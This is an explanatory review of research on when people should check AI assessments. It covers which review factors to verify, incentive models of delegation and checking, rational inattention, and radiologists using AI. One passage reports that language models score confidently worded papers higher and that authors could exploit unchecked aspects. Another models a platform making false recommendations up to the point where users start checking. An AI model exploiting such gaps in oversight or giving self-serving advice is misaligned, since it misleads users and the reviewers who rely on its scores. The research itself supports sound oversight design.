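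### The value of checking one factor

The answer becomes simpler if the best estimate is a weighted sum of the scores and judgements. Tan and colleagues first remove from each human judgement whatever the AI scores can predict:

Lⱼ = Hⱼ − (best linear prediction of Hⱼ from A).

The AI scores contribute the same amount to the estimate whichever factor the reviewer checks, so only the leftover part, Lⱼ, matters for the choice. The value of checking factor j is

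βⱼ² × Var(Lⱼ).

Here βⱼ, the factor's predictive relevance, is the number of points the estimated rating rises when Lⱼ rises by 1. The second term is the variance in the human judgement that the AI scores do not explain.

AI scores can be far from human scores even when the leftover variance is small. Suppose a reviewer would score four research plans at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One program gives all four a score of 0.5, and another gives them 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Both are wrong by 0.2 on average. But the second program is always 0.2 too high, so a formula can subtract 0.2 and recover the reviewer's scores, leaving zero variance. The first program doesn't help distinguish the plans, so it leaves the full variance of the reviewer's scores, which is 0.05.

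The table applies the formula to the foundation's three factors. On every proposal, the software scores the team's experience about 0.5 lower than people do. Its other scores are right on average.

| Factor | Relevance | Leftover variance | Typical AI–human gap | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research plan | 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Budget | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.014 |
| Team's experience | 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

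The reviewer should judge the research plan. Choosing either the most relevant factor or the one with the largest disagreement would lead them to the team's experience. Checking experience is the least useful of the three options, because the formula already adds 0.5. Choosing by leftover variance alone would lead them to the budget, where the software is often wrong but its mistakes hardly affect the rating.

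The best choice can change if some checks take longer than others. Suppose judging a plan takes 40 minutes and judging a budget takes 10. In 40 minutes, the reviewer can judge one plan, which reduces the total squared error by 0.040, or four budgets from different proposals, which reduces it by 0.058.

Noise in human judgements also lowers the value of a check. If each reviewer's score for the plan includes noise with a variance of 0.04, the leftover variance doubles to 0.08, but half of this is noise, so the relevance falls to 0.5 and the value to 0.020. Averaging four reviewers' judgements would raise the value to 0.032.

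When a reviewer can check several factors, their values add up only if the leftover parts are uncorrelated. If they are, judging both the plan and the budget would be worth 0.054. But if there were a fourth factor, feasibility, on which reviewers nearly always repeated their opinion of the plan, it might be worth 0.038 on its own and almost nothing once the plan has been judged. The budget would then be a better second choice. With ten factors and time to check three, there are only 120 possible sets, so a computer can easily compare them all.

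### A test on peer review

Tan and colleagues tested their method on 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Their ten aspects of a paper were originality, clarity, rigour of evidence, significance, experimental design, reproducibility, coverage of related work, limitations, ethics and potential for future work.

Three language models scored the papers on every aspect, although GPT-4.1 scored only 1,995 papers. The human judgements were averages across each paper's published reviews. The researchers fitted the formulas to predict the reviewers' average overall score, on a scale from 1 to 10. They used 80% of the papers for fitting and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

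The table shows the average error in points, using ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum.

| Information used | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores only | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| AI scores and three random aspects | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
| AI scores and the three most relevant aspects | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.682 |
| AI scores and the three with most predicted disagreement | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.555 |
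| AI scores and the three with the highest value | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.510 |
| All ten human judgements, without AI scores | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects did nearly as well as judgements on all ten, and slightly better for GPT-5-mini. Three can beat ten here because the formula with three human judgements also used the AI scores, while the one with ten did not. Compared with choosing well, choosing at random was 0.08 to 0.17 points worse with two or three aspects, and choosing by predicted disagreement was 0.08 to 0.14 points worse with two. Choosing by relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons, probably because a highly relevant aspect can have little leftover variance, as with the team's experience.

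The results were similar for accept-or-reject decisions. The formula ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 67 to 81% of the time with AI scores alone, 87 to 91% with three human judgements added, and 86 to 88% with all ten human judgements and no AI scores.

Used alone, GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. When asked directly for an overall score, it was wrong by about 1.87 points on average. Using past reviews to fit a formula to its aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.7, without any human judgement of the new papers. Correcting the AI's consistent errors in this way helped more than adding the three human judgements, which reduced the error by about another quarter of a point.

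Tan and colleagues chose these older, cheap models with an inexpensive first stage in mind. Newer models vary widely in severity. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested several on a set of papers, half of which had been accepted. By default, Gemini 3 Flash accepted almost every paper, GPT-5.4 Mini rejected almost every one, and GPT-5.5 rejected far more than it accepted. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. For rejected papers, the median rating was 4 from each of human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

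Which aspects people should check depends on how well the model tells papers apart, but not on its average severity, since the formula corrects for that. A conference that switches to another model should therefore estimate the values again. The newer models still miss differences that people see. Human reviewers rated the papers that ICLR chose for talks well above those it chose for posters, with medians of 6.5 and 5.33, but none of the three models distinguished between the two groups.

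### The same three aspects for every paper

The rule selected the same three aspects in every split and for all three models: rigour of evidence, originality and significance. When there was time to check only two, it always selected rigour of evidence and usually originality, but with GPT-5-mini's scores it selected significance instead of originality about 22% of the time.

The simple formula chooses the same aspects for every paper because it averages over all papers. Tan and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule that could choose different aspects for each paper based on that paper's AI scores. With two or three aspects, the adaptive rule's error was 0.010 to 0.028 points higher than the formula's. An editor who had guessed the formula's three aspects in advance would have got exactly the same result as the formula, so on this data its main benefit was identifying a sensible list without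 guesswork.

The model suggests why adapting didn't help. If the best estimate is a weighted sum and the leftover variance of each factor is the same in every case, checking a factor is equally useful whatever the AI scores are. An adaptive rule can do better only if the AI has different weaknesses in different cases and its output gives some sign of which ones apply.

Tan and colleagues simulated such a situation with eight factors and three equally common types of case. For each type, the AI score was uninformative on one important factor and only weakly informative on a second. These two factors differed between types, and the type could be identified from the AI output. The table shows the squared error when a person checks two factors and 4,000 past cases are available for learning the rules.

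| Who judges what | Squared error |
|---|---|
| AI scores only | 8.76 |
| People check a fixed pair of factors, learned from data | 4.71 |
| People check the best possible fixed pair | 4.62 |
| People check a pair chosen for each case, learned from data | 3.83 |
| People check the best possible pair for each case | 3.09 |
| People judge all eight factors | 1.42 |

Adapting to each case beat even the best fixed pair, given enough past cases to learn from. With 500 past cases, the fixed pair was still better, at 4.81 against 5.01, but the adaptive rule overtook it at around 1,000. An earlier version of the adaptive rule, which estimated values differently, still trailed the fixed pair at 32,000 cases. The improved version subtracts the average value of all the factors in each case, so it has to learn only the differences between factors.

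The ICLR test had about 2,700 papers to learn from, which would have been enough to find differences as large as those in the simulation, though there may be smaller ones. When the researchers grouped papers by type, the rule for two of the three models usually selected significance instead of originality for people to check in theory papers. This choice makes sense, but it didn't reliably reduce the error. In 48 comparisons with the fixed list, grouping was significantly better in 2 and significantly worse in 12. More specific aspects might reveal larger differences, since each aspect here is broad and has a single AI score.

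Studies of images give more support for choosing checks case by case. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes systems that first predict features a person can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the species. A person can correct a feature before the system gives its answer. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues chose which features to ask about by combining the AI's uncertainty about each feature with that feature's influence on the answer. Choosing separately for each image worked better than a fixed order on pictures of birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. On the bird pictures, the combination also worked better than uncertainty or influence alone, much as the formula of Tan and colleagues would suggest.

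The best simple rule for choosing which features to correct varies between datasets. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that halving the error on bird pictures took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain features came first. On pictures of skin conditions, the best practical rule was to correct the feature with the largest expected effect on the prediction, though its advantage over random order was smaller. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also directs people to the features most likely to change the prediction.

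In the study by Chauhan and colleagues, the answers to the system's questions came from dataset labels rather than live people. The bird labels described what was typical of each species. In one picture the bird's wings were closed, so the system asked about their shape. It received the right answer, but a person looking at the same picture might not have been able to give it. Asking a person about what the AI can't see is useful only if the person has information about it that the AI lacks.

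### When the reviews supply both the judgements and the target

The human judgements behind the ICLR results are scores that a language model extracted, one for every aspect, from the original reviewers' written reviews. The same reviewers' overall scores were the target. A reviewer who intends to give a low score will usually explain what is wrong with the paper, so the extracted judgements partly restate the score they are meant to predict. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their results too optimistic.

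They therefore ran a second test, using one reviewer's aspect judgements to predict the average score given by the paper's other reviewers. Adding all ten of the reviewer's judgements to the AI scores reduced the error somewhat. Adding just two well-chosen aspects achieved 86 to 94% of that reduction, and adding three achieved 89 to 95%.

Those percentages are almost as good as before, but the full reduction in error was only 0.016 to 0.043 points. In the main test, checking three aspects reduced the error for GPT-5-mini by 0.236 points. The second test therefore supports the choice of aspects but gives much less reason to expect a large benefit from checking them.

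Noise in reviewers' judgements also explains some of the drop. The main test averaged the judgements of all a paper's reviewers, usually three or four, so "three aspects" meant three judgements from each of several people. One person's judgements are noisier than that average, and so is an average that leaves one reviewer out. Konan and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which two committees considered the same papers. One committee would have rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted.

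In five of six comparisons, a formula using only AI scores predicted the other reviewers' opinions better than one using all ten of a single reviewer's judgements. For GPT-5-mini, the error was 0.771 points with the AI scores and 0.854 points with the reviewer's judgements.

Even if a formula predicted a paper's average score exactly, that score would be an imperfect measure of the paper's quality. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance in different research areas. And if past reviewers undervalued unconventional ideas, the formula will direct attention to whatever best predicts that reviewers will undervalue them again.

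### Protecting rare but important factors

When Tan and colleagues had the rule select a small number of aspects, it never selected ethics. Only 1.6 to 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, and the extracted score was a neutral 0.5 whenever a review didn't mention an aspect. The human judgement of ethics therefore hardly varied, so it had almost no leftover variance.

A similar calculation for the foundation shows how the formula can give too little weight to a serious problem. Suppose 2% of proposals have a grave ethical fault that the software always misses. A reviewer would score those proposals 0 for ethics and all the others 0.5. The leftover variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5², or about 0.005. For checking ethics to be worth as much as checking the research plan, such a fault would have to lower the rating by about 1.4 points. If past reviewers took off less, the formula would rank ethics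 below the plan, however much harm the project might cause, because it counts only the error in the rating.

Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation decide in advance which factors a person must always judge, and apply the formula to the rest. Protecting a factor uses up one of the reviewer's judgements. For GPT-5-mini with ridge regression, the error with three judgements rose from 0.475 to 0.487 when one of them had to be on ethics. A fourth judgement brought it back to 0.475. Across 36 comparisons, the error with a protected factor was within 0.0071 points of the ordinary rule's error with one judgement fewer.

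The aspects that people don't check are also open to manipulation. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared confidently and hesitantly worded versions of the same 504 ICLR papers, and six language models all tended to score the confident versions higher. Authors could exploit this, especially if they knew that people would check only the same three aspects each year. Having people review every aspect of some randomly chosen papers would help catch such problems.

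### What a partial review saves

Reviewers' time is scarce. The 2026 ICLR conference needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026). But Tan and colleagues did not measure or claim any time savings. They point out that a reviewer has to read most of a paper before judging even one aspect of it.

Suppose reading a paper takes four hours and judging each aspect takes another 15 minutes. Reviewing ten aspects then takes 6.5 hours and reviewing three takes 4.75, so the reviewer makes 70% fewer judgements but saves only 27% of the time. An editor could instead send the evidence to a specialist in methods, and the originality and significance to someone who knows the field. That might improve the judgements, but it would take 8.75 hours in total if both had to read the whole paper. Checking fewer aspects should save more time where the evidence for each is separate, as with the laboratory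 results and scans in a medical record.

Live reviewers may also behave differently from the reviewers whose past work supplied the data. If they see the AI scores first, they may adjust their own judgements towards them, which would reduce the extra information that makes their checks worthwhile. Tan and colleagues therefore advise collecting a reviewer's judgement before showing them the AI's reasons. Another option is to give an AI report to only one of two referees. Tan and colleagues would leave the final decision to a person who can see which factors nobody has checked and can ask for a fuller review.

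## Will a rational reviewer check as much as the institution wants?

So far, we have assumed that the screening office decides which files its clerks review and that the clerks review them properly. In practice, each clerk chooses how closely to read a file, and the office may see only the final decision. Even a clerk who reasons perfectly may check less than the office would like, because the clerk does all the work of checking but bears only some of the consequences of a mistake.

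Suppose the clerk counts the effort of a review as a loss of 0.15 and bears a third of the office's losses, for example through a smaller bonus. Reviewing an application with a score of 0.10 is worth 0.36 to the office but only 0.12 to the clerk, so the clerk skips it. The office wants reviews of applications with scores between 0.054 and 0.536, but the clerk reviews only those between about 0.12 and 0.32. If the clerk's share of the losses were below 22.5%, the clerk would review nothing.

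The clerk knows exactly how accurate the software is, and skipping the review is their best choice, so this isn't automation bias. The people in all the models below reason this well. The next section covers experiments on how much effort real reviewers make.

### Doing the task, checking the AI or trusting it

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort to put into checking the answer, and redoes the task by hand after finding an error. The probability of success is

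(1 − d) × w + d × a + d × (1 − a) × c × w,

where d is the share of tasks the worker delegates, w is the worker's probability of being right, a is the AI's, and c is the share of AI errors that the worker catches. The three terms cover tasks done by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker catches and puts right.

Suppose the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Working by hand gives 75% and unchecked delegation gives 65%. If the worker delegates and catches 60% of the AI's errors, the success rate is

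0.65 + 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.8075,

or about 81%. The worker has to catch at least 38% of the errors for delegation to match working by hand.

Two of the formula's assumptions favor checking: the worker never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and is as likely to succeed on the tasks the AI got wrong as on any others. If those tasks are harder and the worker gets only half of them right, catching 60% of the AI's errors gives an accuracy of 75.5%, hardly better than ignoring the AI.

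The worker's decision to check depends on payoffs. In the main example from Huang and colleagues, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The worker bears the full cost of their effort, and the institution bears an additional cost equal to 30% of that, for example through higher pay for heavier work. Relative to the effort cost each bears, success therefore matters about six times as much to the institution as to the worker.

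The table applies these payoffs to a worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the task by hand. The only useful check catches 60% of the AI's errors. It also takes 2 units of effort, plus the effort of redoing the tasks where it finds an error.

| Worker's choice | Success rate | Effort | Payoff to worker | Payoff to institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 75% | 2.00 | 2.50 | 6.90 |
| Delegate without checking | 65% | 0 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
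| Delegate and check | 81% | 2.42 | 2.89 | 8.27 |

The worker's favourite option is the institution's least favourite. Checking raises the success rate by 16 percentage points, which is worth about 2.2 to the worker and 4.1 to the institution, but it costs the worker 2.42. The worker would check if it cost less than about 1.8, while the institution would prefer checking to manual work even if it cost 6.5.

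### Sudden switches

A small change in a worker's circumstances can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a worker is so bad at spotting AI errors that checking is never worthwhile. Delegating without checking lowers their success rate by 10 percentage points, and so their expected payoff by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, but saves them the effort of doing the task. If that effort rises from 1.39 to 1.41, they switch from doing every task by hand to delegating every task, and their success rate falls from 75% to 65%.

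The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in d. If delegating one task is better than doing it by hand, delegating all of them is better still. Huang and colleagues also added a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, since a mixed routine might be awkward to manage. Some workers then delegate only part of their work and the switch is more gradual, but workers still over-delegate.

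Getting better at checking can also make a worker switch from doing tasks by hand to delegating them. In the main example, a worker who spends effort s on checking catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α is their skill at checking. Suppose doing the task by hand takes this worker 1 unit of effort. They do everything by hand until their skill reaches 0.353. Just above that, they delegate everything and catch about 35% of the errors, which gives a success rate of 74.1%. For the worker, the effort saved just offsets the extra failures, but the institution is worse off by about 0.2 per task. It benefits only once the worker's skill passes about 0.39.

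Better AI can lower quality in the same way. Suppose another worker succeeds 75% of the time, can't usefully check the AI, and incurs a cost of 1 by doing the task by hand. If the AI is right 67% of the time, this worker ignores it, because delegating would cost 0.08 × 14 = 1.12 in extra failures and save only 1. If the AI is right 68% of the time, the extra failures cost 0.98, so the worker delegates everything and the success rate drops from 75% to 68%. The success rate then rises as the AI improves, but it stays below what the worker would achieve alone until the AI is as good as the worker.

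Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on one radiologist reading 38 cases. A reading counted as a success only if it matched experts' opinions on all 14 conditions. The radiologist succeeded in 17 cases without AI and 15 with it, and the AI alone succeeded in 14. The radiologist took about a third less time per case with AI. In the model, these figures imply that the radiologist caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But this estimate depends on a one-case difference between the AI alone and the radiologist with AI, and Huang and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a test.

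### Advice that arrives before an investigation

In that model, the worker decides how hard to check a finished answer. Often, though, the AI assessment comes first and the person then investigates the case itself, as when a doctor sees a risk score before deciding which tests to order. *Does AI Help or Harm?* analyses this situation using rational inattention, a theory in which people can learn anything about a case, but learning takes effort. They choose what to look into and stop when more certainty is no longer worth the effort.

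The usual measure of that effort is the expected drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log p over the possible answers. With two answers, entropy is 0.69 at 50–50 and 0.33 at 90–10, so moving from the first to the second counts as 0.37 units of effort. The person maximises the decision's payoff minus this effort. The paper defines decision quality as the payoff alone, because the patient or employer typically sees the decision but not the effort behind it.

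In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may have a mild illness, a severe illness or a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Not treating has a payoff of zero. The AI reports only whether the illness is severe, and it is always right.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Payoff from treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
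| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe illness | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without AI, the doctor investigates every patient to some extent, at an average cost of 0.244, and achieves a decision quality of 0.364. With AI, the doctor treats the severe cases, sends everyone else home and investigates nobody. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, to 0.1 × 3 = 0.300.

The doctor stops investigating because the AI has removed the best reason to investigate. Without the AI, an investigation might reveal a severe illness, worth 3 to treat. Among the patients the AI has cleared of severe illness, a third have the mild illness, worth 1 to treat, and two-thirds would be harmed by treatment. Finding out which is which would be worth 0.33 per patient on average but cost 0.64. A less thorough investigation isn't worthwhile either. The AI's advice therefore helps the severely ill and spares a few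 patients harmful treatment, but the mildly ill lose more than the others gain.

The doctor is much better off, because the payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If the hospital pays for the doctor's time and could use it elsewhere, it may also see this as an improvement. With entropy costs, advice never lowers the payoff after effort, but the paper gives an example with a different measure of uncertainty in which advice lowers both that payoff and decision quality.

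### Why two possible answers are safer than three

The paper proves that advice never lowers decision quality when only two answers are possible, whatever the actions and payoffs. For example, a clerk in the screening office starts with a 0.20 probability that an application is ineligible, and finds it worthwhile to keep investigating until that probability either falls to 0.05, when they approve, or rises to 0.50, when they reject. The expected loss is 0.25 if they approve and 0.50 if they reject. The clerk ends at 0.50 a third of the time, so the average loss is 0.33.

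Now suppose an AI score moves the clerk's starting point before the investigation:

- If the score is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30, the clerk still investigates until reaching 0.05 or 0.50. The average loss stays at 0.33, and the advice has only saved effort.
- If the score is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, the clerk approves at once when it is 0.02. But the clerk is then surer than an investigation would have made them, and the average loss falls to 0.27.

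Advice can stop this clerk from investigating only if it makes them at least as certain as they would have become without the advice. When there are three possible answers, advice can settle one question but leave the reviewer unwilling to investigate another, as happened with the mildly ill patients.

The guarantee assumes that people can investigate as much or as little as they like. It can fail if a review is all or nothing, as in the office's original example. Suppose every application has a 0.10 chance of being ineligible. A clerk who bears all the losses reviews every file, and the average loss is 0.14. The office then introduces calibrated software that gives half the files a score of 0.05 and the other half 0.15. At 0.05, a review is worth only 0.13, so the clerk skips it, and the loss on those files is 0.25. At 0.15, the clerk still reviews, and the loss is 0.16. The average loss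 rises from 0.14 to 0.205, even though only two answers are possible. Including the clerk's effort, the total falls slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28.

The theorem extends a result from *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024), which studied the simplest case, with two answers, two actions, equal rewards for getting either answer right, and entropy costs. In that case, machine input always improved overall accuracy but could increase one type of error, such as false positives. An institution that cares more about false positives than its reviewers do could therefore be worse off despite the better accuracy.

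Machine input could also make people work harder, particularly when they were short of time or doing several things at once. For example, a busy clerk who would have approved a pile of applications unread might open one after seeing its worrying score.

Advice can also be safe when there are more than two possible answers. *Does AI Help or Harm?* shows that it is safe if the task is to put each case in the right category, all categories matter equally and effort has an entropy cost. If some categories matter more than others, advice is still safe with three categories but can fail with four.

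The paper's example has three serious categories, each with a probability of 12.7% and worth 30 if the person gets it right, and a routine one with a probability of 62% and worth 5. Without advice, the person never answers "routine", because even a blind guess at a serious category is worth 3.8 on average and a guess of "routine" is worth 3.1. They spend their effort on telling the serious categories apart. In four cases out of five, the AI's advice raises the probability of "routine" to 70%. The person now often answers "routine" and puts less effort into telling the serious categories apart. Decision quality falls by only 0.6%.

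More informative advice can lower decision quality before raising it. In the treatment example, suppose the AI system reports whether the illness is severe for only a share of patients. As that share rises from zero to 100%, decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the AI then starts giving a full diagnosis for some patients, quality rises again, but it doesn't return to 0.364 until about 21% of patients get one.

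Advice that is easier to understand can also reduce quality. If reading the AI's output takes more effort than investigating directly, the doctor ignores it and investigates as before. If reading it takes no effort, the doctor uses it and stops investigating. If the effort is somewhere in between, the doctor may skim the output, learn less from it and still not investigate.

An organisation that records only final decisions could miss the cause of such a fall. The paper recommends also recording which tests people order and which records they open after they see the advice.

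### When the adviser has an interest in the answer

The AI systems in these models report honestly, but a company that supplies assessments may not if it earns more from one decision than from another. In *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, Gao and Ma (2026) study a platform that knows whether a product is good and profits from selling it either way. Users can find out the truth at a cost that varies from person to person.

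A user checks a recommendation if the expected loss from trusting it exceeds the cost of checking. If a bad product costs the user 1 and a check costs 0.15, the platform can give false recommendations up to 15% of the time before the user starts checking. If every user were alike, lowering the cost of checking would always force the platform to be more honest.

When users differ, the platform must weigh the gain from more false recommendations against the loss from more users checking. If it earns nothing from products it doesn't recommend, it adds bad products until increasing their number by 1% would reduce the number of users who buy without checking by 1%. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, product quality is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the average cost of a check is 0.05. About 21% of recommendations are then false, and 57% of users accept recommendations unchecked. If the average cost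 rises to 0.06, about 23% of recommendations are false.

However, making checking easier can backfire if some users find it much harder than others. Suppose a platform has 100 good products, each worth 2 to a user, and 100 bad ones, each worth −1. Checking a product costs 0.25 for the 70% of users who are careful and 0.90 for the 30% who are busy.

1. The platform can recommend the good products and 33 bad ones without anyone checking, since just under 25% of its recommendations are false. It then sells 33 bad products per user.
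2. If it recommends all 200 products, the careful users check and refuse the bad ones, while the busy users buy everything. It then sells an average of 30 bad products per user, so it prefers to stop at 33.
3. A new tool makes checking a fifth cheaper for everyone, so the costs fall to 0.20 and 0.72. The platform can now include only 25 bad products before the careful users start checking.
4. Selling 30 is better than selling 25, so the platform gives up on the careful users' trust and recommends everything.

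Both groups are worse off. The busy users buy 100 bad products each instead of 33. The careful users avoid the bad products but spend 200 × 0.20 = 40 on checking, more than the 33 they used to lose. If the tool had also reduced the busy users' checking cost to 0.20, the platform would have cut its bad recommendations to 25.

Gao and Ma find a similar jump in a richer example with the same 70–30 split. When checking becomes slightly easier, false recommendations jump from about 28% to 48% of all recommendations, and users' welfare falls by 6%. The same reversal can happen without two distinct groups if enough users find checking very hard. But if checking becomes easy enough, users gain even from a platform that recommends everything.

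These reversals occur only if the platform can commit to a policy, perhaps because it has a reputation to protect. A platform that decides about each product separately treats users' trust as fixed and keeps recommending more bad products until they are no more profitable than the safe alternative. For instance, if the safe product earns a quarter as much as selling a bad one, the platform stops when only a quarter of users buy without checking. Making checking easier then never increases false recommendations. Commitment still benefits users overall, because however hard checking is, a platform that can commit makes no more false recommendations than one that can't.

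The economics of paying to check an interested party's report goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, a firm borrows money, and only the firm knows its earnings unless the lender pays to verify them. If the two sides must agree on a fixed rule for when to verify, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount, and the lender checks only if the firm reports earnings too low to pay it. The lender doesn't need to check high reports because the firm never gains by exaggerating its earnings.

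The same reasoning supports Medicare's rule that a clinician must examine every refusal, a rule that the value of review alone didn't justify. The contractors can profit from refusals, so a wrongful refusal may be the error they have most reason to make. But Townsend assumes that a check always reveals the truth, and a clinician may only glance at the file.

### Pay, liability, training and audits

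The obvious remedy is to give reviewers a larger stake in the outcome. A screening clerk who bore all of the office's losses instead of a third would review exactly the files the office wants reviewed. But the reward has to reflect those losses, and pay for accuracy does not. At a score of 0.10, a clerk who approves every application unread is wrong 10% of the time, and so is a clerk who reviews them all. Reviewing replaces most of the wrongful approvals with wrongful rejections, which harm the office much less, but a clerk paid only for accuracy gains nothing by doing it.

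Liability can go wrong in a similar way. If the office penalises clerks for wrongful approvals but never hears about wrongful rejections, a clerk can avoid every penalty by rejecting everything without opening a file.

Bonuses also cost money when they don't change behaviour. Huang and colleagues consider a bonus of 1 for each success, which the institution pays out of its own gain. Suppose two workers are so bad at checking that it isn't worthwhile for either of them. For the first, the task costs 1.45 by hand. With the bonus, this worker stops delegating and does the work, and the institution's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3 per task. For the second, the task costs only 1, so this worker was already doing it by hand, and the institution pays an average bonus of 0.75 per task for nothing. With only these two types, the bonus is worthwhile if more than about a third of workers are like the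 first. Huang and colleagues also consider setting a different bonus for each worker, but the institution would then need to know each worker's abilities.

A larger stake doesn't necessarily undo all the harm from advice. If the doctor's stake in every outcome doubles in the treatment example, the doctor again investigates, to some extent, the patients the AI has cleared of severe illness. Decision quality is still about 5% lower with the AI than without it, compared with 17.6% lower with the original stake. A later section discusses another approach, withholding the advice until the doctor has investigated.

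If the institution can observe checking, it can pay for it directly. In the main example from Huang and colleagues, a payment of 0.2 per unit of checking effort makes more workers check and narrows the range of workers for whom AI lowers quality. But it also makes delegation more attractive to people who were working by hand. For example, a worker with a checking skill of 0.30 and a cost of 1 for doing the task by hand switches to delegating and checking. Their success rate falls from 75% to 74.6%, and the institution pays them 0.19 per task for the checking. Because the payment rewards effort rather than errors found, an office that measures effort by how long a file stays open may also pay people who keep files open without checking them.

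Training in how to spot AI errors tackles the problem more directly. Huang and colleagues find that improving workers' checking is usually a cheaper way to reach a required standard than making them faster at the task, if an extra unit of either skill costs the same. That comparison depends on how the model scales the two skills, so it is a weak guide to real training budgets. A little training can also backfire. The worker in the earlier example started delegating at a skill of 0.353, before they were good enough at checking. With a skill of 0.6, that worker would catch half of the AI's errors and succeed 78% of the time. An institution could therefore ask people to keep working by hand until they pass a test of how well they check AI output.

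Random audits can enforce checking that the institution can't see. Townsend shows that verifying reports at random can leave both sides better off than the best fixed rule. In the screening office, suppose the manager telephones the employer for a random 5% of applications and fines the clerk for any wrong decision. The fine for a wrongful approval is five times the fine for a wrongful rejection. A clerk who otherwise bears none of the losses would find it worthwhile to review an application with a score of 0.10 only if the fines were at least 8.3 for a wrongful rejection and 42 for a wrongful approval, in units where a review costs 0.15. Diligent clerks would also be fined, because they are still wrong one time in ten, and would pay an average of 0.06 per file.

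## What do people do with an AI assessment in experiments?

The reviewers modelled so far check less only when the burden of checking outweighs the benefit to them. Real reviewers can also do the review and then misjudge how much an AI assessment should change their minds. In experiments, people have given AI too little weight and have also accepted its obvious mistakes, sometimes within the same profession.

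### Radiologists, an AI system and a patient history

The most detailed evidence comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They reported how likely each condition was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI system, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, not the clinical history.

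Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' cases in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups show how a radiologist's opinion of the same case changes when they see the AI's probability.

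Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

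The AI's average effect on radiologists' accuracy was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and fell when the probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that a condition was absent did worse. These losses suggest that the radiologists made mistakes when combining the AI's information with their own.

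### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The AI evidence is the ratio of how often the AI gives this score to patients with the condition to how often it gives it to patients without the condition. A radiologist who makes no mistakes has b = d = 1 and works out the AI evidence after allowing for what they already know from the X-ray. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and the radiologists made no such allowance. Since 0.88 is fairly close to 1, the examples below give the radiologist's own opinion its full weight.

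The first mistake is giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of a condition, which is odds of 3 to 7. The AI then provides new evidence, a low score that is nine times as common in patients without the condition as in patients with it. The radiologist should divide the odds by 9, which gives 3 to 63, or a probability of about 5%. A radiologist who gives the AI a weight of 0.26 instead divides the odds by 9 to the power 0.26, or about 1.8, so the probability falls only to about 20%.

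This mistake wastes information, but it can't make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. The radiologist moves towards the correct probability but stops short of it. If this partial move changes the decision, the full evidence would have changed it too.

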